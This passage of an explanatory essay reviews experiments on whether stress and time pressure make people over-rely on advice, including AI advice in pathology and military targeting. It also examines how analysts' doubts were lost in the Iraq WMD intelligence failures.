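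If these results are right, they also fit the popular claim less well than they seem to. In Experiment 5c, anxiety removed the more accurate advisor's advantage. Calm participants gave him 0.23 more weight than the other advisor, and anxious participants gave him slightly less. None of the eight experiments varied how confident the advisor sounded, but if confidence works like accuracy, a frightened manager would distinguish less between a confident advisor and an unsure one. Confidence may work differently, because noticing a tone of voice takes less thought than using a track record.

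### Who held the data

Harvard investigated Gino, then a professor at its business school, over other papers. The investigation found that her research on lying and cheating relied on falsified data, and the university revoked her tenure (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Simmons (2024) writes in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that he and his colleagues had alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies. Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit but stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca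 Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

None of this shows that anything is wrong with the anxiety paper, but it makes the original data more important. Many Co-Authors invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to say who handled the data for each study. Brooks and Schweitzer both said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they didn't know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. Brooks once had the raw data for Experiment 5c but no longer does. The two clearest results on discernment come from Experiments 5a and 5c, and neither co-author could fully account for how the data for those two were collected.

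The site posts these answers without checking them, and Gino did not take part. In *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project*, on the website Francesca v. Harvard, she objects that the project cannot verify what co-authors say and lets others blame her for their own flawed studies.

In the version that Brooks reprints, the text on Experiment 3 says that anxious participants were less self-confident, but the printed self-confidence averages are 3.62 for them and 3.00 for the calm group. The two figures may have been swapped, and the original data could settle this.

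There appears to be no published independent replication. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found that gratitude made people more receptive to advice and anger made them less receptive, but it didn't test anxiety.

The size of the effects is another reason to want a replication. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people gave advice 16 percentage points more weight when a description suggested high quality than when it suggested low quality. In Experiment 6, writing about an anxious memory raised the weight by about 36 points. It would be surprising if a short writing exercise mattered more than twice as much as being told whether the advisor is good. Researchers still cite the paper. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists' study, cites it to support a link between low confidence and seeking advice.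 Until someone repeats the experiments, they are weak evidence that anxiety increases reliance.

### Experiments with a stronger stressor

Several other researchers have used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. It reliably raises cortisol, which Gino and her colleagues did not measure.

Cingl used this test and expected stress to make people rely more on others. His participants had to work out which of two bags the computer had picked, one with mostly blue marbles and the other with mostly yellow. In one round, the blue bag held ten blue marbles and five yellow, and the yellow bag the reverse, so one blue draw made the blue bag 67% likely and two made it 80%. Participants stated a probability after each draw. They then saw which bag other players thought more likely and could revise their answer. Because the correct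 probability can be calculated, Cingl could check whether people gave others' choices too much weight or too little. Stress did not change how much weight participants gave those choices, how they used their own draws or how accurate their probabilities were.

In Cingl's experiment, the screen showed only the colour each of the other players favoured, so a player who was 51% sure of blue looked the same as one who was 99% sure. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that stress makes people follow others in general, but it can't show whether stressed people follow the most confident person.

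Cingl also describes an older experiment with male US Navy students, which found the opposite. Under the threat of tear gas, both high- and low-status students became more willing to accept a partner's opinion. He points out that the researchers gave no evidence that the students were stressed, and he considers their measure of conformity crude.

Stress can make people harder to influence. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, gave 146 people articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. Half of them had just been through the stress test. Participants rated their concern from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Concern rose by 23 points in the control group and by 11 in the stressed group.

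The researchers summarised this with a formula that works just like weight of advice. They treated the articles as recommending a concern of 81, because about 81% of the statements that took a side were negative. The control group moved 43% of the way towards that figure and the stressed group 23%. The more a person's cortisol rose, the less the articles changed their concern.

Participants who reported feeling more stressed, by contrast, tended to be more worried about triclosan and to write more alarming messages about it. This might help reconcile the results with those of Gino and colleagues, who relied on what participants said they felt. Perhaps feeling anxious makes people more open to influence while the hormonal response makes them less so. That is speculative, because the link with reported stress was only a correlation and participants read articles rather than getting advice from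 someone they could question. Cortisol may also have dulled reactions to bad news in particular. In the flood example, the most confident caller has the worst news, so a manager with high cortisol might discount what he says because it is bad news.

*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* reports a more direct test with a machine advisor. Thirty-six people made everyday decisions with an AI's advice under low, medium or high stress, which the researchers induced with public health emergencies. People under high stress said they trusted the AI less than people under low stress did, but the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly. In interviews, some stressed participants suggested they were more willing to take the AI's advice when a decision affected other people.

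We can conclude little from the lack of a difference in decisions. If the groups were equal, each had only 12 people, which gives a good chance of detecting a difference between them only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The effect of stress on concern in Popovic and colleagues' experiment was less than half that. The fall in stated trust still counts against the idea that fear automatically makes people trust machines.

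Advice may become more useful under stress, whether or not people use it. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) tested 42 people, mostly students, once after the stress test and once after a harmless version of it. Each session had 72 puzzles. For each puzzle, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination of eight items was valuable enough without being too heavy. Higher cortisol was associated with worse decisions and more frequent time pressure, although the time limit was the same in both sessions. Across all participants, decisions worsened mainly on the harder puzzles, and they worsened most when stress and time pressure occurred together. Eye-tracking gave tentative evidence that changes in attention were partly responsible.

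This experiment had no advisor, so it didn't test trust directly. But it supports the earlier assumption about the flood manager, that stress can worsen a person's own judgement, so stressed people may be right to rely more on advice about hard problems. Cingl found no fall in accuracy on his marble task, so researchers need to measure the effect of stress on judgement in the particular task they are studying.

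### Deadlines

*Stuck on Suggestions* provides the clearest recent evidence on how deadlines affect experts' use of advice. In the study, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image.

Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. Reliance here is the distance between a person's two estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the AI's. As with weight of advice, 0 means the person kept their first estimate and 1 means they adopted the AI's, but this measure ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% alone, the AI estimates 60%, and two weeks later the pathologist estimates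 30%. She has moved away from the AI but still scores 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

People's estimates may vary more when they are in a hurry, and random variation alone can raise a score that ignores the direction of change. A separate analysis that took direction into account gave a similar result, with the weight on the AI's advice rising from 0.41 to 0.48. But noisier first estimates could also have contributed to that increase, by making the pathologists' original views look less important. The countdown probably increased reliance on the AI, though perhaps by less than the headline figures.

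More reliance did not lead to more frequent automation bias, which the researchers measured by counting cases in which someone followed the AI from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance or to which images were involved.

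Across all the images, the AI reduced the average error. The countdown raised that error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The AI may have prevented some of the error caused by hurrying, although the difference between those two increases was not statistically significant. But when people followed the AI across the threshold, they corrected 29 assessments and made 38 wrong. The same advice can make estimates more accurate on average and still cause more wrong decisions near a cut-off.

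Other experiments on deadlines had conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Rice and colleagues (2008), who found more dependence on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less. Cingl describes another experiment in which hurried people imitated others more. Their cortisol rose slightly, but people with stronger bodily responses imitated more whether or not they were hurried.

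The timing of the deadline may explain some of the disagreement. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) distinguishes time pressure before people see the AI's suggestion from time pressure afterwards. People hurried beforehand may not have formed an opinion when the advice arrives, while people hurried afterwards may have one but no time to reconsider it. The need for closure and anchoring would both lead people to rely on the AI in the first case and on their own judgment in the second. In the pathology experiment, participants had already judged the images two weeks earlier, but may not have remembered their answers.

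Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with several types of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the different types, and those who tended to over-rely on the AI used them differently from those who didn't. Whether deadlines increase trust in AI may therefore depend on the type of assistance and the person using it.

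For a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) had 71 people play a game in which they decided whether to trust another player, with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant. The study found that neither a timer nor the supposed source affected how often their choices matched the advice. However, Voorter had calculated that the study needed at least 104 people. The timed rounds also always came second, so practice or boredom could have hidden an effect. Participants saw the advice before making any choice, so a match doesn't show that the advice changed anyone's mind.

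All of these deadlines were artificial. The pathology researchers note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from a heavy caseload, not a clock on the screen, whereas a soldier may have only seconds to identify a target.

### The robot and the staged fire

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people to a room, and the researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants then followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

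The experiment shows that people will follow a robot in what looks like an emergency even after seeing it fail. The apparent emergency makes it more realistic than a study of coins in jars, and the results of the follow-up tests are especially hard to explain as sensible reliance. But the experiment doesn't show that people followed the robot because they were afraid. Everyone in the main experiment heard the alarm, so there was no calm group for comparison, and the same people might have followed the robot in a routine drill.

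We also can't tell from this experiment how much the robot's poor record mattered, because everyone in both groups followed it. Some participants may have assumed that a robot installed to guide people out of a building could direct them to exits they didn't know about, or that researchers wouldn't let it lead them into danger. The robot never expressed more or less confidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether people follow machines because the machines seem sure.

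### The experiment the claim needs

The results vary as much as the methods do:

| Study | Stressor | Sample | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keinan | Threat of electric shock | 101 students | Options considered (no advisor) | Fewer before answering |
| Gino and colleagues | Anxious film, music or memory | 979 people, eight experiments | Use of advice; discernment | More use, poorer discernment; co-authors lack the data |
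| Cingl | Trier Social Stress Test | 140 people | Weight on others' choices | No change |
| Popovic and colleagues | Trier Social Stress Test | 146 people | Influence of alarming articles | Less influence |
| *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency* | Public health emergencies | 36 people | Trust in an AI; decisions | Less stated trust; no significant change in decisions |
| Doroc and colleagues | Trier Social Stress Test | 42 people | Decision quality (no advisor) | Worse |
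| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Ten-second countdown | 28 pathology staff | Reliance on an AI | Slightly more |
| Voorter | Timer | 71 people | Choices matching advice | No change |
| Robinette and colleagues | Smoke and fire alarm | 26 people | Following a robot | Everyone followed; no calm group |

Testing the popular claim requires an experiment that varies both the decision-maker's stress and the advisor's expressed confidence. None of these experiments did, though others may have.

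Such an experiment would need four groups: calm and stressed people, each with a sure or an unsure advisor. If the weights people give to advice have a standard deviation of 0.4, and stress widens the gap in weight between sure and unsure advisors by 0.15, detecting this with 80% probability would take about 220 people per group, or nearly 900 in total. That is over six times as many as Cingl tested, and half of them would have to go through the stress test. Letting each person hear both kinds of advisor could reduce the number considerably.

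With a small change to Cingl's marble task, researchers could test whether stressed people give more weight to a stated confidence of 99% than probability theory warrants, and whether calm people do the same. The screen would show how sure the other players were, as well as which colour they favoured.

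## Experiments in which soldiers and cadets receive AI advice

The few experiments with soldiers and cadets mostly found them reluctant to follow AI advice, though the design of the experiments accounts for some of that reluctance. Armed forces now use AI to propose and identify targets, and legal scholars and ethicists often assume that officers will approve whatever it recommends. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that people repeat this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom without good evidence.

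### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, going by the shape of its wings and tail. The task went as follows:

1. Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
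2. They then saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each. The last five were harder.
3. After each answer, a "team member" recommended friend or enemy. This was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".
4. Participants kept their first answer or switched.

In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final. In the other rounds, the advice was randomly right or wrong, so even the "extensively tested" sources were right only about half the time. Participants got feedback only in the practice rounds, so they had little opportunity to discover this.

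People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the source as well tested raised this by less than 2 percentage points. People switched more often for the human than for the AI when the source was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, the chance of switching when the advice came from an AI was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for those with middling scores, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

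The downward part of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. The curve also shows how often people switched, which isn't the same as over-trust when half of the advice is right. More usefully, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose with AI background from around 50% to nearly 70%, which suggests that those with more background were better at telling good advice from bad.

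The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People with so little skill had good reason to follow a source that had supposedly passed extensive tests. By that standard they trusted the advice too little, but their lack of trust didn't affect their scores because the advice was random.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger.

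| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the third row automation bias and the fourth algorithm aversion. They left out the harder rounds, in which participants could not check the advice for themselves.

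Both percentages are shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those with correct advice, where automation bias was impossible. They therefore understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate from their model that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and civilians an 18.2% chance.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the cadets did not switch in 229 of these. If all 229 were refusals to accept a correction, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in about nine of every ten of the 258 rounds. Yet the same cadets got 77% right in practice. So in most of the 229, the cadet and the AI must have agreed, and there was no different answer to switch to.

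If the cadets did as well under time pressure as they had in practice, correct advice contradicted them about 59 times, and they kept their own answer in about 30 of those cases. By this rough estimate, they rejected good advice 30 times and accepted bad advice 20 times, a much smaller imbalance than 229 against 20. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but these counts don't establish that. The nearly identical figures of 44% and 45% also don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI advice. Civilians were wrong more often to begin with, so correct advice would have contradicted them more often.

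The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, though the reason is unclear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may have helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill. The civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, when most people had less experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. This is true of the first answer, but less clearly so of the decision to trust an algorithm.

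Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing (0.085 compared with 0.046), and it made little difference whether the source was a human or an AI. The matched civilians switched about equally often in both cases (0.117 and 0.114). The ratios are more informative than the absolute rates, because overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary statistics (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians).

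Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. The response was reasonable, since a testing record is normally a good reason to trust a source. In this experiment, though, the sources described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

### A replica of a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security writer Schneier (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

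Shereshevsky and his colleagues found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

This is the best evidence so far that soldiers don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. But it only shows how much they trust an AI relative to a human, and whether they trust the AI too much depends on how accurate it is. Suppose only 70% of proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 90% of those proposed by human analysts and 80% of identical ones proposed by an AI. These officers trust the AI less than the analysts, but they still approve more of its strikes than they should.

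The greater reluctance when many civilians might die may arise because officers find it harder to justify a killing that a machine recommended, even if they think the AI is just as likely to be right.

The effect of the explanations is also unclear. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, only the second experiment included them, as three pieces of source data. If so, other differences between the two experiments may have helped close the gap. Even if the explanations closed it, they may have made officers more willing to approve bad recommendations as well as good ones, much as adding a range led more people to follow random baseball forecasts. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. The most direct test of that would be whether officers who saw explanations rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

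### Labels on a gunner's screen

In the Australian study *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. In each of twelve clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips showed labels while the trainee was deciding, and others had none. The labels looked like those of AI object-recognition software and could be right or wrong.

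The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they blurred the footage for another 27. The labels still had no significant effect. These trainees decided correctly 72% of the time with wrong labels, 69% with correct labels and 67% with no labels.

Each of these percentages is based on at most 108 decisions, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 18 percentage points or more. The study could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Kahn and colleagues found in civilians.

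The researchers' model estimates that, with clear footage, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle, but only a 32% chance when he carried an oddly shaped camera, meaning that most trainees shot the man with the camera. Correct labels did not noticeably improve decisions overall, although the model did not estimate their effect for the camera in particular.

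The researchers told trainees before the clips began that the labels could be wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that this warning may have led some to ignore the labels. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which was sensible because about half of the labels were wrong. Some also said the clips felt slow and lacked urgency, which gave them plenty of time to judge what they saw for themselves.

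### Ignoring a machine that is no better than a coin

In the aircraft experiments and the Australian one, the AI was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so its advice was no better than a guess. The best policy was to ignore it, and a participant who did so out of stubbornness would look well calibrated.

Suppose a cadet who is right 77% of the time on her own faces 100 aircraft. If she never switches to the machine's answer, she gets 77 right. If she always follows the machine, she gets 50 right when it is right half the time, and 95 when it is right 95% of the time, which is 18 more than she gets on her own. We can't tell from experiments with a useless machine whether soldiers would recognise a good one, or whether a long run of good advice would make them stop checking.

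These studies also provide little evidence about advisors who sound sure, because none of the four varied an advisor's tone or its stated probability of being right. In the aircraft experiments, "high confidence" meant that the source had passed extensive testing, not that it was certain about a particular aircraft. A system with an excellent testing record could still report that it is only 55% sure of an answer.

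Nobody in these experiments was in danger either. The countdown in the aircraft task put some pressure on participants, but only during the first identification, before any advice arrived. People switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the switching to time pressure. The Israeli participants judged simulated strikes, and a commenter on Schneier's post wonders whether they were more careful because researchers were watching. Accounts of real operations describe much hastier approval.

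Even soldiers who distrust a machine may approve many of its mistakes if it makes enough recommendations. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts finding 100 targets in a year and an AI generating 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers wrongly approved 10% of the analysts' targets and only 2% of the AI's, they would make 10 mistakes a year with the analysts and about 365 with the AI.

### Does answering first protect people?

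Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and the screen reminded them of it when they made their final choice. This favours keeping the first answer because it gives people something to compare the advice with, makes changing that answer an admission of error, and makes keeping it the easy option. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who also judged the images alone first, seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the AI was right.

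Two experiments outside the military varied whether people made their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes one in which trainee teachers chose teaching plans for classroom scenarios. Those who made their own judgement first were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation into their final plan. Those who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than people with no AI. Judging first helped mainly when the AI was wrong.

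*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found something similar in legal judgements. People were closer to what the testimony indicated when they judged before receiving wrong AI support than when they judged after it. Because this compares judgements made without the AI to judgements made with it, it shows that wrong support made judgements worse, but not that people who have already answered will keep their answers once they see the support.

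*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often trusted unreliable AI advice in simulated decisions to kill. In the first experiment, 135 people each played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

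When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but their accuracy was only 54% after the robot disagreed. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

This looks very different from the 23% switching rate in the aircraft survey, partly because of how switches were counted. The 23% is a share of all answers, including those the advice supported. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so if people in the survey rarely abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly 46% of disagreements. The same calculation gives up to 28% for the cadets.

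The rest of the difference may depend on how much people trusted their first answer. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen only briefly and could not look at again. Those who deferred to the robot had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. A gunner with clear footage or a cadet with a guide to wing shapes has evidence to weigh against the machine's advice. Answering first therefore probably protects people who have some grounds for their answer much more than people who feel they are guessing. If fear makes someone doubt her own judgement, it could remove that protection even when her first answer was good.

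### When the machine's account comes first

With many military systems, an officer can't give a first answer before seeing the advice, because the software proposes the target. She starts with the software's assessment and looks for reasons to reject it, and she may not look for long under a deadline.

The Israeli and Australian experiments came closer to this situation. The Australian trainees saw the labels while they watched the clips. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which outlines the Israeli project, describes personnel assessing intelligence from an AI or from human analysts, and doesn't mention them making a judgement of their own first. Neither study found excessive deference, so the order of events can't be the whole reason soldiers resisted AI advice. But the trainees could see the stranger for themselves,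 and the Israeli result only compares the AI with human analysts.

Putting the machine's account first would probably increase reliance most when people have little other evidence, as it did when people with no idea of the answer consulted an AI about films. It would also make over-trust harder to measure, because people would have no first answer to switch from. Researchers would have to compare separate groups who received correct advice, wrong advice or none, as the Australian study did with its clips. Repeating the aircraft task with a machine that is usually right, and randomizing whether cadets answer before or after seeing its account, would show how much of their resistance came from answering first.

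Participants in all four studies also knew when their advice came from an AI, but senior commanders may not. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports delivered to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A commander who would question an AI's recommendation has no reason to do so if it reaches him as ordinary intelligence.

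## Official inquiries into intelligence failures

Leaders lost track of where their intelligence came from well before AI produced any of it. In February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Almost all the evidence for this came from one Iraqi engineer. The CIA had never managed to debrief him, and some of its officers suspected that he was making things up. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about the officers' suspicions.

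Investigators of an intelligence failure can read secret documents and question the people who wrote them. Inquiries are therefore good at tracing how analysts' doubts get lost before they reach leaders, but much worse at showing whether leaders trust confident advisors too much.

### Iraq, October 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question. In one issued in October 2002, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that these judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The WMD Commission, a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, called them "dead wrong", according to the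 Arms Control Association. The Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report, *Case Study*, gives a detailed account.

Agencies usually take several months over an estimate. A senator asked for this one on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies held one marathon meeting where they might have held several, and a committee of nuclear experts never met to discuss the most disputed evidence. The commission still concluded that the deadline did not substantially affect the judgments. That relies heavily on the opinion of the people who drafted them, but it is plausible, because the agencies' language on biological weapons had been hardening for two years:

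| Date | What US intelligence told policymakers |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Iraq could have biological weapons |
| December 2000 | "We cannot confirm" whether Iraq has produced biological agents |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" Iraq has developed mobile production units |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

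The engineer, whose code name was Curveball, was the main reason for the change. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, and US defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, but the others had supplied one report each, and defence intelligence had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but a reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

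In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. On 19 December, one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. A weapons analyst argued just as hard that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, later asked the same analyst about Curveball and received strong assurances.

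Accounts of what happened next differ. The division chief remembers warning McLaughlin in person, then mentioning the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Powell's speech. He recalls Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and adding that he was exhausted. McLaughlin does not remember the conversation, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball on the call. The commission could not determine who was right, but it found that the criticism became less pointed when officers wrote it down and as it was passed up through the CIA.

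The commission blamed CIA leaders for treating the analysts' confidence as reason enough to dismiss the doubts, which resembles the confidence heuristic seen in the laboratory. However, both sides at the December meeting sounded sure, and the weapons analyst seems to have won because she was the recognised expert. Her expertise was in biological weapons, but the question was whether a particular man was lying, and a chemical engineer can describe a plausible factory in detail whether or not it exists.

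### Caveats that leaders were unlikely to notice

The estimate did contain warnings, including an admission that analysts knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War. But this admission came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The document was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, which encouraged people to read only the key judgments at the front. In May, the White House had separately asked for an unclassified paper, and when officials tried to make the two documents match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments.

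More seriously, the phrase "most agencies" hid a disagreement about the evidence. The CIA concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but would not have done so without evidence that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes suitable for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which had more nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for something else but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other purchases. Each agency had rejected the other's main reason, but a leader would have seen two agencies in agreement.

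Analysts also lost track of their doubts when they based one judgment on another. Some had been coming to think that Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons persuaded them otherwise. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq is making biological weapons, and 80% sure that if so, it is also making chemical ones. With no other reason to suspect chemical weapons, the analyst should be 64% sure of them. A third step of the same kind should lower the figure to 51%, but an analyst who treats each earlier judgment as certain would still be 80% sure.

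The president's daily intelligence brief made matters worse. Its articles were short, and their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text. Repeated articles based on the same source looked like independent confirmation. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, analysts often answered it in another article, which could make the subject look more important to the other officials who read the brief.

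The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. A committee under Lord Butler found in 2004 that the dossier may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer" intelligence than there was (PBS, 2004). It also found that Tony Blair may have reinforced this impression by calling the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Butler called it a serious weakness that the dossier left out the intelligence committee's own warnings (RFE/RL, 2004). The dossier also included an unclear claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler found no deliberate distortion by officials (Arms Control Association).

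In *Plan of Attack* (2004), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that President Bush was unimpressed by a CIA presentation on Iraq's weapons in December 2002 and asked whether this was the best evidence available. George Tenet, the CIA director, replied that the case was a "slam dunk". In his 2007 memoir, Tenet wrote that he had meant only that the CIA could make the public case stronger, and that the remark did not lead to the war. The two accounts differ on whether Tenet was reassuring a doubtful president about the evidence or discussing how to persuade the public.

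### Overconfident, under pressure or already decided

There are three common explanations for the failure, and only two of them involve leaders being misled by confident advice.

There is strong evidence that the analysts were overconfident. They told the commission that they had sincerely believed their judgments, and they explained away evidence that didn't fit. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool them. The Senate committee called this groupthink, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

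Leaders may also have pressed for certainty. The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment because of political pressure, but pressure can work without an order. Analysts expecting war leaned towards the worst case without telling readers. One official said the Department of Energy "did not want to come out before the war" with a denial that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to the British Academy, Lord Hutton, a judge who led a separate inquiry in Britain, thought Blair's staff may have "subconsciously influenced" the chairman of the intelligence committee over the dossier's wording. Asking people whether they gave in to pressure will not detect subconscious influence.

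The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden change in the October estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) pointed out that the commission wanted leaders to push analysts harder, which would be bad advice if too much pushing had caused the failure.

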